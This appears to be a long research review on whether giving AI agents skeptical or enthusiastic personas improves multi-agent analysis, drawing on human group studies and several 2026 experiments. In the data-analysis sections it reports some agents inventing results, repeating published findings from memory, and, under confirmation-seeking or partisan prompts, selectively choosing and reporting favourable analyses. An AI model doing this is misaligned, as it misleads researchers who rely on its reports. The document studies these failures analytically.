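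Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help, but it didn't. Groups set up to disagree solved the problem 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups set up to agree. One possible reason is that Stasser and Titus tried to create disagreement indirectly, by giving people different facts. At most 15 of their 57 groups ended up with the intended pattern of opinions.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues instead had 447 students read their sheets and state their preferences, then formed groups with the right mix of opinions, so the disagreement was authentic. They excluded 14 groups whose recordings had failed, which left 135.

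| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed and nobody was right | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed and one was right | 42 | 62% |
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when every member was wrong. The size of this benefit is uncertain because there were so few groups, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the 19-point gain runs from 3 to 35 points. Groups gained more when one member was right, even though that member didn't have enough facts to prove it alone. The amount of disagreement didn't matter. Groups that split two to one chose correctly about as often as groups whose three members all preferred different candidates.

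The recordings suggest why disagreement helped. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. The groups that disagreed also spent less of the discussion repeating what everyone already knew. As a result, they said more about C, even when nobody favored C at the start.

The facts were distributed the same way in the first three rows of the table, so dissent must explain the differences between those rows. But it helped by bringing out facts that someone in the group already had. Sharing all the facts from the start raised the success rate by 93 points, from 7% to 100%. Disagreement raised it by 19 points when everyone was wrong and by 55 when someone was right.

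Dissent has less to offer AI agents that work from the same documents. They have few private facts for an argument to bring out, and the designer can share any they do have by copying everyone's notes into one file. Dissent has more to offer when agents do separate research. A skeptic that has run a control experiment and an enthusiast that has tested a new application each know something the other doesn't. So the value of mixing their temperaments depends partly on whether the temperaments lead them to collect different evidence.

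More varied opinions also raise the chance that somebody starts out right, which can look like a benefit of debate. In a 2002 experiment, some of the same researchers found that groups of three with three different preferences solved a hidden profile 50% of the time, compared with 5% for groups that split two to one and 0% for groups that agreed. But there were only three options, so a group with three different preferences always included someone who was right. Repeated runs of a single AI agent can also raise the chance that at least one answer is right, if their answers vary enough.

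Groups may also be able to have the livelier discussion without initial disagreement. Hidden-profile groups make better decisions when they have a norm of critical discussion, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that with such a norm, even groups that start in agreement might behave like groups that disagree. The equivalent for AI agents would be to give them all the same prompt to share unusual facts and question the leading answer.

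### Diversity in working teams

Laboratory groups discuss an invented problem for less than an hour. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports, most of them about real organizations, to test whether diverse teams do better in general. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods before the analysis, which left less room to choose a method because it gave a favorable result.

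The average correlation between cognitive diversity and performance was 0.020, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.001 to 0.039. Even if this correlation were entirely causal, a team one standard deviation more diverse than average would perform only 0.02 standard deviations better. The average correlation was 0.014 for demographic diversity and 0.042 for diversity in job function or time in the organization. All three correlations varied widely. For cognitive diversity, Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80% of the underlying correlations lie between about −0.17 and 0.21, so diversity goes with noticeably better performance in some settings and noticeably worse in others.

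Research is one of the settings where diversity is more closely linked to team performance. For all kinds of diversity combined, the correlation with performance was 0.058 in research and development teams and 0.020 in other teams. The correlation was similar, at 0.056, when the outcome was creativity or innovation. But the advantage in research teams came mainly from job-related diversity, and a correlation of 0.058 accounts for only about a third of one percent of the variation in performance.

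The meta-analysis by Wallrich and colleagues is only weak evidence about mixed epistemic temperaments, because few of the studies measured anything like them. "Cognitive" diversity mostly meant differences in level of education or degree subject. Diversity of personality comes closer, but there was too little data to show whether it mattered. The results do justify suspicion of confident claims that diverse teams perform better. Correlations were stronger in articles that set out to test the effect of diversity than in articles that reported it incidentally, so reading only the former gives too favorable a picture.

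A small average effect could also hide a benefit that appears only at moderate levels of diversity. In *The Impact of Cognitive Style Diversity on Implicit Learning in Teams* (2019), Aggarwal, Woolley and colleagues studied 98 teams with different mixes of cognitive styles, the ways people habitually process information, for instance in words or in pictures. Collective intelligence, a team's general ability across many kinds of task, was highest in teams with a moderate mix of styles and lower in teams with very little or very much diversity. Very diverse teams probably do worse because people who think very differently have trouble understanding one another.

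The teams with higher collective intelligence also learned faster over ten rounds of a coordination game. In such games, players choose how much effort to make without talking to one another, and everyone's reward depends on the lowest choice. To succeed, players must anticipate what their teammates will do, which is a different skill from working out whether a hypothesis is true.

Claims that there is a best level of diversity also need careful testing. Wallrich and colleagues found 33 reports that looked for a curved relationship, but only one tested properly for a turning point. Most relied on a statistical result that can also occur when the benefit of diversity levels off without declining.

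Political conviction resembles an epistemic temperament more than a degree subject does, because it affects both what people initially believe and which evidence they trust. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019), in *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, analyzed millions of edits to Wikipedia articles about politics, social issues and science. They estimated each editor's politics from whether that person contributed more to liberal or to conservative articles. Balanced teams of liberals and conservatives produced better articles than one-sided teams. The effect was clearest for political articles but appeared in science articles too. Polarized teams also debated at greater length and more substantively than teams of moderates on the articles' discussion pages, and they appealed more often to Wikipedia's policies.

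Editors choose which articles to work on, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment, but it suggests that lasting disagreement can be productive when people share rules for settling it. An editor who can't convince an opponent can still ask for a reliable source. The two sides probably also know of different sources, which makes a polarized article something like a hidden profile.

### Opponents who agree on a test

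In an *adversarial collaboration*, scientists with opposing views design a study together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the practice as an alternative to exchanges of hostile articles. It is probably the scientific institution most similar to an AI team of skeptics and enthusiasts, except that the participants have real convictions and have often invested whole careers in them.

The Cogitate Consortium published a large example, concerning two theories of consciousness, in *Nature* in 2025. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts it to other regions. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system act as a unified whole, and its supporters expect the relevant activity mainly toward the back of the cortex.

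Proponents of both theories worked with researchers who were committed to neither. Before they had any results, they agreed on the experiment, the predictions on which the theories differed, and how to interpret each possible outcome. Then 256 people looked at clearly visible images for varying lengths of time while the researchers recorded their brain activity with three methods.

Both theories got some predictions right and some important ones wrong. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronized as long as an image was visible, but the researchers didn't find this. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity when the image disappeared, but this was mostly absent. The prefrontal cortex also carried less information than expected about some aspects of what people were seeing.

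The leading proponents on both sides kept their theories and disputed how much the failed predictions mattered. Zollman's doctors would have moved toward agreement, but the scientists, unlike the doctors, could question the link between their theory and the prediction. The study was still useful to everyone else, because the proponents had committed to their predictions in advance and couldn't easily claim that their theory had predicted something different.

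AI agents could copy this procedure. Before anyone analyzes the data, the skeptic and the enthusiast would each write down which result would count against its view, and an agent with no stake in the question would run the analysis. This could work without either of them changing its mind, but they would have to notice when a proposed test is unfair, which is harder to copy. The neuroscientists knew their own theories in great detail and had strong reasons to object to a bad test. Two copies of one model may have the same blind spots about the test, even when prompted to argue fiercely.

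### From people to copies of one model

Authentic dissent has two easily confused benefits. It stimulates other people to think, and it is evidence that the disputed claim is false. Suppose a colleague objects to 80% of the false claims she hears and 20% of the true ones. She is four times as likely to object to a claim if it is false. Someone who gave a claim a 50% chance of being false should therefore raise that to 80% when she objects.

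An AI skeptic that objects to every claim provides no evidence that a particular claim is false, since it objects to true ones too. One that objects to 90% of false claims and 60% of true ones provides only weak evidence: if a claim has a 50% chance of being false, an objection raises that chance to 60%. The skeptic's reasons may still be valuable if another agent or a computer can check them. But a team that counts its objections as votes should first find out how often it objects to true claims.

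People also bring knowledge to a team that no role could give them. A sociologist and a geneticist have read different papers and made different mistakes, and this is often why they disagree. Agents that run on one model have the same training, so they start with the same knowledge. A designer can give them different documents, tools or experiments, but any benefit may then come from the different information, and the agents might do just as well without contrasting personas.

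In other respects, the human evidence may be too pessimistic about AI teams. Wallrich and colleagues suggest that diversity has small average effects partly because two forces cancel out: people with different backgrounds have more ideas between them, but they may also divide into camps and cooperate less. Long arguments can also make people dislike their team and withdraw from its work. AI agents have no careers or friendships to protect, and a designer can make them continue a discussion for as long as it is useful. But they tend to conform, so their disagreements may not last even without these human problems.

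## Do assigned dispositions change how an AI agent investigates?

A persona prompt might change only an agent's tone. A "skeptic" could write "however" more often and still run the same tests. Complete data analyses are a good place to look for a deeper effect, because an analyst makes dozens of decisions between opening a dataset and reporting a conclusion. A disposition can affect any of these decisions, including which people to leave out, how to measure the outcome and what to adjust for.

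### People with the same data

Human analysts can reach very different conclusions from the same data. In a 2018 study led by Raphael Silberzahn, 29 teams tested whether soccer referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, or from slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players to nearly three times the odds.

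Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, repeated the exercise in political science, asking 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The answers ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. Neither the researchers' characteristics nor their recorded decisions explained much of this spread, although differences in skill and confirmation bias, in which researchers find reasons to prefer analyses that suit their beliefs, are both plausible causes. Balaji and colleagues put the unexplained share of the variation at 95.2%. Some of it may not be disagreement. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, points out that the teams could choose among six policy areas and several measures of immigration, so they were partly answering different questions.

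In both studies, analysts' prior beliefs had little association with their findings. That doesn't settle whether belief matters, because nobody can assign beliefs to people at random, and researchers who disagree about immigration may also differ in training and field. With AI agents, an experimenter can change the belief and keep everything else the same.

### Five prompts for a statistician

Bertran and colleagues gave their AI statisticians three tasks. One used the soccer data. Another used a randomized trial to estimate how AI assistance affects the time programmers take to finish their work. The third used American election surveys to examine whether people who watch more television news hold policy positions that fit their ideology more closely. Each task fixed the quantity to estimate, so that agents couldn't disagree merely by answering different questions.

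The experiment used four language models and five personas, for a total of 4,946 runs. In pilot runs, some agents had invented results or repeated the published soccer findings from memory. Bertran and colleagues therefore had a separate AI auditor read the full transcript of every run, including the code and its output. The auditor passed 3,303 runs, or 67%.

| Persona | What the prompt conveys | Runs that failed the audit |
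|---|---|---|
| Negative | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Standard | No view | 23% |
| Positive | The hypothesis is true | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Find the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | Maximizing support is the main goal | 57% |

On all three datasets, runs with the strongly confirmation-seeking persona supported the hypothesis more often than runs with the negative persona. The gap was 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 on the programming trial. The audit narrowed the differences between personas but did not remove them.

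These large gaps come mainly from direct instructions rather than temperament. The confirmation-seeking prompts tell the agent to search exhaustively through subgroups, transformations and model types, to use one-sided tests, and to present the most supportive defensible result as the main one.

The relevant comparison for temperament is between the negative and positive personas, which expect different results but aren't ordered to find them. Bertran and colleagues call the difference between their results modest. On the soccer and programming data, both personas' p-values (which measure how surprising the data would be if there were no effect) were almost indistinguishable from the neutral persona's. Expecting a result also didn't make agents more likely to produce an analysis that failed the audit, but ordering them to find one more than doubled the failure rate.

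Changing the language model also changed the results. On the soccer and programming data, agents with the same persona could reach quite different conclusions when they ran on different models. A designer who wants analysts that disagree may get as much disagreement from adding a second model as from prompting an agent to be skeptical.

### A hundred analyses and one report

Belief had a much clearer effect in an experiment by Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. They chose four questions on which published research disagrees:

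- Does immigration affect support for the welfare state?
- Does coffee affect health?
- Does social media affect teenagers' mental health?
- Does the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affect body mass index?

On immigration and coffee, the two personas expected effects in opposite directions. On social media and gut bacteria, one persona believed in the effect and the other doubted it, which makes them close relatives of the enthusiast and the skeptic. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all had the same instruction to analyze the data rigorously. None had orders to reach a particular result. Each persona had 20 agents per question, and every agent followed the same schedule:

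1. In Round 1, the agent designs and runs ten analyses.
2. In each of nine more rounds, it looks back over its results, explains what it would change and runs ten more. It varies the outcome, the sample, the statistical method and other choices.
3. It picks one of the 100 analyses as its main finding.
4. A second agent checks the chosen analysis and repairs errors. A reviewer that runs on another company's model then passes or fails it.

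The reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports, and the results count only those.

For immigration, the agents estimated how much the probability of supporting government welfare programs changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. Pro-immigration agents tended to report increases, and anti-immigration agents tended to report decreases. Their estimates differed by an average of 0.020, or two percentage points of support. Miao and colleagues calculated a gap of 0.028 for 42 of the human teams in the study by Breznau and colleagues, so the agents' gap was 72% as large. Similarly, on the other questions, pro-coffee agents found coffee better for health than anti-coffee agents did, and believers reported larger effects than skeptics for both social media and gut bacteria.

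Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The gap between the personas shrank to 0.008 but remained. The data can't have caused it, because both personas had the same data and there was no longer a real link to find.

In the logs, the personas' Round 1 results were nearly identical on all four questions. The prompts had already told the agents what to believe, so those beliefs seem to have had little effect on their opening plans. The results diverged once the agents had earlier results to react to, and the gap widened from round to round.

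Miao and colleagues describe two agents that found similar weak negative associations between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent took this as evidence that immigration lowers support. The pro-immigration agent suspected that other differences between countries had produced the association, and planned to adjust for them. That suspicion was reasonable, and a careful analyst on either side could have raised it, but it is biased to raise it only when the result is unwelcome. Flores's gritty person shows the same bias when explaining away bad news.

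Reactions like these led the agents to choose different measurements. An analyst can measure immigration as a stock (the share of residents born abroad) or as a flow (the net number of people arriving). In this dataset, stocks tended to give negative results and flows positive ones. The odds that a pro-immigration agent used flows were 2.2 times those for an anti-immigration agent. In the other decisions too, the more positive a choice's usual results, the more the pro-immigration agents favored it (a rank correlation of 0.72).

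The gap widened again when agents chose which analysis to report. On every question, the chosen analyses leaned further toward the agents' personas than the average analysis in Round 10. Selection can have a large effect even when two agents have run the same analyses. Suppose both have run the same 100, and the estimates form a bell curve around zero. If one agent reports a random positive estimate and the other a random negative one, their reports will differ by an average of 1.6 standard deviations.

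A prompt can therefore change an investigation itself, including which analyses an agent runs, how it reads them and which one it reports.

### Why belief mattered more in one experiment

Bertran and colleagues found that belief alone had little effect, while Miao and colleagues found that it had a large one. The difference is probably due partly to the schedule. In Miao's experiment, the personas also barely differed after one round, but they then had nine more rounds to react to results before choosing among 100 analyses. Bertran's agents were free to revise their work but were not required to search as widely or choose from as many analyses.

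The prompts differed too. Miao and colleagues' prompts did somewhat more than state a belief, although the paper describes them as doing only that. The immigration personas had strong political opinions about immigration law as well as a view of the evidence. The prompt also described the agent as trusting its own judgment about which findings were credible, and every round opened with an instruction to recall its perspective. The enthusiast in the first experiment had a less partisan prompt, which included an instruction to be open about how strong the evidence was.

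Two other explanations are less convincing. Miao and colleagues let agents choose what to measure, while Bertran and colleagues fixed it, but a gap between the personas remained when Miao and colleagues prescribed both the outcome and the measure of immigration. The datasets in the first experiment may have left agents less room to reach different verdicts, but that can't be true of the programming trial, where explicit orders moved the verdicts by 66 points. The result is also unlikely to be specific to one model, because the immigration gap appeared again with OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.4.

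Running each experiment's prompts on the other's schedule would show how much the prompts and the schedules each contributed. For now, designers can reasonably expect a disposition to have little effect when the agent makes a single quick pass through the data. It is likely to matter more in a long search, where the agent has many chances to react and choose.

### The disputed comparison with people

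Based on the 72% figure, AI agents with opposed beliefs seem to behave much like human partisans. This similarity is less certain than the gap between the agents, because researchers disagree about whether the human partisans differed at all.

In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalyzed the human immigration study, sorting 71 teams by the views on immigration policy their members had stated before seeing the data. The average estimated effect was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. After adjustments for academic discipline, experience and team size, the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams grew to 0.085 (standard error 0.031). Five design decisions accounted for 68% of that gap. One was whether to measure immigration as a stock or a flow, and the AI agents also differed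 on this choice. The human data didn't include the analyses that teams had tried and dropped, so Borjas and Breznau couldn't tell whether teams tried different analyses or chose differently among the ones they tried.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, argue that the result depends on a coding error that effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams, all of which went against the ideology hypothesis. With those estimates restored, the effect is no longer statistically significant. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains that each of these teams was the only one in its discipline category, so adjusting for discipline removed its influence on the result. It adds that Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 versions of the analysis and found a significant effect only in the original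 and two close variants.

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, call the claim of a coding error false and stand by their conclusions. In their original paper's own robustness check, ideology had an effect at the 10% significance level in 88.2% of 883 versions of the analysis. Each side has run many defensible analyses of the same data and found that most of them support its view. Only nine teams counted as anti-immigration, so the data may be too limited to settle the disagreement.

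The benchmark that Miao and colleagues used has a further problem. According to their methods section, they sorted the human teams by belief in the hypothesis and labeled the believers "anti-immigration". *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reports almost no correlation between belief and political stance (−0.08), and no significant effect of belief on the estimates. The 72% figure therefore comes from comparing agents that had both a political stance and a matching belief with people sorted by belief alone.

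The resemblance between the agents and the human teams also depends on the measure. When Miao and colleagues compared Z-statistics (each estimate divided by its standard error, a measure of statistical significance), the partisan gap was 5.7 for the agents and 0.6 for the human teams.

The experimenters assigned the AI personas and kept everything else the same, so the prompt must have caused the gap between the personas, regardless of how human partisans behave.

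### How long a disposition lasts

Each agent in the immigration experiment finished in about 15 minutes. A research project can involve many more decisions, each made in light of how the last one turned out. *THEATRON* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested personas over a longer series of choices, though in stock trading rather than research. On each of 102 trading days, a language model read the price of Apple or Tesla shares, recent news, company filings and the result of its previous decision, then chose to buy, hold or sell. The model had an overconfident, loss-averse or herd-following persona, or none for comparison. The experimenters used four models and ran each combination five times.

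The personas changed how the agents acted, and all 24 comparisons with the no-persona baseline were statistically significant. Overconfident agents bought or sold more often than agents without a persona, by 23 to 97 percentage points depending on the model and the stock. Herd followers were 32 to 67 points more likely to buy after a rise and sell after a fall. Rewording a persona usually had less effect than switching to a different one.

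However, a persona can have a lasting effect without creating a lasting temperament, and the personas failed in two opposite ways. Some reduced the agent to a single habit. With the overconfident persona, Gemini 2.5 Flash bought Tesla on all 102 days in all five runs, regardless of the news. Other personas produced inconsistent behavior. GPT-5.4-mini, given the same overconfident persona, varied so much between runs that its final returns had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points on Apple and 22 on Tesla. Adding a worked example or asking the model to reason step by step changed its behavior but didn't reliably fix either problem. Extra training, tested on one small model, didn't reliably fix them either.

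The loss-averse persona, which is in effect a rule about how to respond to bad news, is the most relevant to research teams. Wang and colleagues expected it to make an agent more inclined to hold after a loss than after a gain. This tendency was stronger than in the no-persona baseline in only two of eight combinations of model and stock, and no difference from the baseline was significant. By contrast, personas that gave agents a general push toward trading more, or toward following the price, reliably had that effect.

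Readiness to revise is a rule of that kind. If research personas fail in the same way, an AI skeptic may keep objecting through a hundred decisions without becoming easier or harder to convince as the evidence changes.

Two features of the benchmark limit how far its results generalize. First, the program included the persona in the prompt for every decision, much as Miao and colleagues reminded their agents in every round, so neither experiment tests whether an agent drifts from a persona it received only once, at the start of a long project. Second, none of the four models was among the strongest of 2026, and better ones might apply a persona with more judgment.

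### A different analysis can be a worse one

Shuffling the immigration data removed any real effect, so the shuffled data come closest to a question with a known answer. The opposed personas still reached opposing conclusions, and the gap between them was 40% as large as on the real data. The shuffled data may have contained some pattern by chance, but it would have been the same for both personas. The assigned beliefs therefore added bias, at least in this case.

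The true effect in the real data is unknown, so we can't tell which persona came closer to it. Miao and colleagues pooled 4,392 acceptable analyses from the pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral agents, and 71% gave a negative estimate. The majority could still be wrong, because popular methods can share a flaw. In the study of human teams, anonymous peer reviewers who had seen the designs but not the results gave moderate teams the highest average score (0.35 on a standardized scale, compared with 0.03 for anti-immigration teams and −0.33 for pro-immigration teams). Strong views may have led to poorer analyses, but Borjas and Breznau note that the reviewers may instead have preferred conventional ones.

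Reviewing the finished report is a weak defense against this kind of bias. The AI reviewer passed 86% of the agents' reports, and a majority of each three-person panel of human experts accepted 31 of the 40 reports in a sample. The reviewers judged one analysis at a time and couldn't see the other 99 from which the agent had picked it. Miao and colleagues therefore propose judging a result by where it falls among all the acceptable analyses. A methodologist on an AI team would likewise need the full log of what its teammates had tried, as the auditor had in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues.

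Pairing opposite biases doesn't guarantee that they cancel out. Suppose a skeptic's estimates of an effect are 0.002 too low and an enthusiast's are 0.006 too high. Their average is 0.002 too high. If each were off by 0.004 instead, the average would be right. The two agents disagree by 0.008 in either case, so the designer can't tell from the size of their disagreement whether their biases cancel. A neutral agent might have been closer to the truth than their average.

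Opposed personas can still make a search more thorough. The two sides' analyses overlapped a good deal, but each side spent more time on choices that the other tended to neglect. Miao and colleagues used both sides, along with neutral agents, to map how far the answer depends on the method. That benefit comes from keeping all the analyses, so a team that keeps only one favorite from each side loses most of it.

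## Do agents with different dispositions make different mistakes?

A skeptic and an enthusiast can run different analyses and still be wrong about the same things. Combining their answers makes a team more accurate only if their mistakes differ, so that one agent's error offsets another's or falls on a question the others get right.

### What disagreement is worth

For teams that average numerical estimates, Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby worked out the value of disagreement in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1995). Suppose the true value is *t*, agent *i* estimates *xᵢ*, and the team reports the average, *x̄*. Each agent's error, *xᵢ* − *t*, is the sum of its distance from the team's average, *xᵢ* − *x̄*, and the team's own error, *x̄* − *t*. Squaring this sum produces the two squares and a cross term. The cross term disappears when we average over the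 agents, because distances from an average add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives:

(*x̄* − *t*)² = average of (*xᵢ* − *t*)² − average of (*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²

The team's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the spread among their answers, so for a given level of individual accuracy, more disagreement lowers the team's error.

But a persona prompt can change individual accuracy too. Suppose a drug shortens an illness by 10 hours, and two neutral agents both estimate 13. Their average is off by 3, for a squared error of 9. A skeptical prompt lowers one estimate to 9, and an enthusiastic prompt raises the other to 17. The variance of the estimates grows from 0 to 16, but the agents' average squared error also grows by 16, from 9 to 25. These increases cancel out, so the team's average is still 13 and its squared error is still 9. Personas improve the team's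 estimate only if they move the average closer to the truth.

### Counting independent agents

Over many questions, we can measure how far two agents' errors go together with a correlation, *r*. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. If every agent's errors have variance σ² and every pair has correlation *r*, the average of *n* agents has an error variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent agents has a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of agents:

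*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

When the correlation *r* between agents' errors is 0.5, three agents are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones. The effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, so even a thousand agents would be equivalent to fewer than two.

Copies of one model are usually far from independent. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models. On math, science and general-knowledge questions, five copies of one model were equivalent to between 1.06 and 1.40 independent agents. When the copies estimated unfamiliar quantities, about 87% of their squared error came from a bias that the model repeated each time it answered the same question. Averaging can't remove a bias that every copy shares, so a persona would have to change the bias itself to help.

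Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026), in *Social Chain of Thought*, measured how much different personas reduce the correlation between agents' errors. They gave one model the personas of five medical specialists, chosen to suit the patient, and tested the system on 570 written cases. With Qwen-2.5-32B, the correlation fell from 0.690 between agents with the same persona to 0.648 between agents with different ones. Three agents are therefore equivalent to about 1.31 independent ones instead of 1.26. With a Gemma model, the correlation fell from 0.667 to 0.644, which makes three agents equivalent to about 1.31 independent ones instead of 1.29.

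Even these small gains are uncertain. The Qwen figures come from seven pairs of agents with the same persona and 18 pairs with different ones, and their confidence intervals overlap. The personas also differ in medical specialty rather than temperament. The complete system found more of the correct diagnoses than a single agent, 61% compared with 53%, but its answer was a list, so one specialist could add a correct diagnosis that the others missed.

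The formula is exact for averages when all the agents have the same error variance and the same correlations, but it is only a guide for votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. A panel of 11 stronger and weaker models was equivalent to 3.83 independent judges, but its vote was right only 91.5% of the time. The outcome of a vote also depends on how accurate the voters are and whether a majority of them are wrong about the same question.

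### A skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tested a panel much closer to the skeptic, enthusiast and methodologist. Three agents running on GPT-5.5 Chat had to decide whether a piece of evidence supported a claim:

- The skeptic looked for contradictions, gaps and parts of the claim that the evidence didn't support.
- The advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences as support, and rejected a claim mainly when the evidence clearly contradicted it or was missing.
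- The domain expert checked whether the evidence covered the claim's details, such as names, quantities and relationships.

Each agent first gave a verdict, a confidence rating and its reasons without seeing the others' answers. It then read their arguments and could change its verdict. A fixed program combined the results. If two agents agreed, the panel normally adopted their verdict, and the skeptic could veto a claim only when there was no majority. If no rule decided the outcome, the panel abstained, which counted as a wrong answer.

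Ji tested each of 1,950 examples from six datasets with all six speaking orders. Half of the examples were supported by the evidence and half were not. The last two columns show the error correlations between pairs of agents.

| Dataset | Single agent | Panel | Difference (points) | Skeptic and advocate | Advocate and expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC (subtly edited Wikipedia facts) | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
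| Composed (four Wikipedia claims joined together) | 48.5% | 50.5% | +2.0 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| RAGTruth (answers based on retrieved documents) | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| HaluEval (answers to questions) | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| WiCE (detailed Wikipedia claims) | 82.8% | 80.9% | −2.0 | 0.29 | 0.93 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 | 0.38 | 0.89 |

Only the gains on VitaminC and Composed and the loss on SciFact were statistically reliable. None of the differences can be attributed to the personas or the debate alone, because the single agent ran on a different model, GPT-5 mini. When Ji used a reasoning model as the single agent instead, the large gain on VitaminC became a small loss.

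The correlations are between members of the panel, so the choice of single agent doesn't affect them. When all three pairs are included in the formula, the panel was equivalent to between 1.07 independent agents on Composed and 1.44 on WiCE. Ji had no panel of three identical agents for comparison, so we can't tell how much the personas lowered the correlations. The agents also read one another's arguments, which may have raised the correlations.

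The advocate persona made little difference on Composed, a dataset in which a claim counts as supported only if all four of its parts are. The panel recognized just 3.8% of the supported claims. The advocate was supposed to accept claims readily, so it should have recognized many more, but its errors were almost identical to the skeptic's.

The skeptic's errors were most distinctive on WiCE and SciFact, yet the panel scored lower than the single agent on both. An agent can have distinctive errors because it makes extra ones. The advocate and the domain expert also made very similar errors on these datasets, and they could outvote the skeptic whenever they agreed.

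The second round brought little new content. Ji measured how far each second-round argument was in meaning from everything in the first round, and the median distance was 0.068, where 0 means that an argument adds nothing. But panels tended to reject more claims when the skeptic spoke first and to accept more when the advocate did. On SciFact, accuracy ranged from 73.2% to 81.2% depending on speaking order.

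Ji also tried to improve the personas by having a model rewrite their prompts based on the panel's failures, which produced seven alternatives to the original set. On 120 new examples, the best alternative raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2%, and the gain was similar on a second set of 120. But the first gain was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing seven alternatives, and repeated runs of the original prompts varied by about 3.3 points.

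The best alternative changed the skeptic's prompt to protect valid paraphrases and to treat missing support as a reason to reject a claim rather than abstain. It fixed seven examples and broke none. The original panel had abstained on all seven, so the new prompt helped by making the panel abstain less. The other alternatives solved no examples that this one missed. In 49 of the 120 examples, every version of the panel was wrong, and 40 of these were supported claims that the panel had rejected.

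### A shifted threshold or new information

A team can change its verdicts by moving its acceptance threshold or by learning something new. If it lowers the threshold, it rejects fewer true claims (misses) but accepts more false ones (false alarms). New information can reduce both kinds of error.

The table shows six imaginary claims and the strength of the evidence for each, from 0 to 100. Three agents see the same evidence but have different thresholds. In the last column, the neutral agent has also run a new test, which lowers the evidence for claim 3 to 20 and raises it for claim 4 to 80. A cross marks a wrong verdict.

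| Claim | Evidence | Enthusiast (accepts at 30) | Neutral (accepts at 50) | Skeptic (accepts at 70) | Majority vote | Neutral with new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, true | 90 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 2, true | 65 | Accept | Accept | Reject ✗ | Accept | Accept |
| 3, false | 55 | Accept ✗ | Accept ✗ | Reject | Accept ✗ | Reject |
| 4, true | 45 | Accept | Reject ✗ | Reject ✗ | Reject ✗ | Accept |
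| 5, false | 35 | Accept ✗ | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6, false | 10 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Errors | | 2 false alarms | 1 miss, 1 false alarm | 2 misses | 1 miss, 1 false alarm | None |

The majority vote always matches the neutral agent's vote, so adding the other two agents doesn't change the result. The enthusiast accepts every claim the neutral agent accepts, and the skeptic rejects every claim the neutral agent rejects.

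The error correlations do not show this. The skeptic and the enthusiast are never wrong about the same claim, and their errors have a correlation of −0.5. Each has a correlation of 0.25 with the neutral agent, so the average is zero and the formula gives the same result as for three fully independent agents. A designer who measures only error correlation could mistake a difference in thresholds for a difference in knowledge.

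Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgments, separates sensitivity (how well a judge tells true claims from false ones) from criterion (how readily it accepts claims). *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to language models that have to decide whether to act. For a model that judges claims, let *H* be the share of true claims it accepts and *F* the share of false ones. The function *z* converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1.

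- Sensitivity, *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), measures how well the model tells true claims from false ones.
- The criterion, −½(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)), measures its threshold. A positive value means it is reluctant to accept claims.

Dong and colleagues altered the internal activity of several models, which shifted their criterion without significantly changing their sensitivity. Accuracy rose in models that had been too cautious and fell in those that had been too ready to act. The same push toward skepticism could therefore help a team on one dataset and harm it on another.

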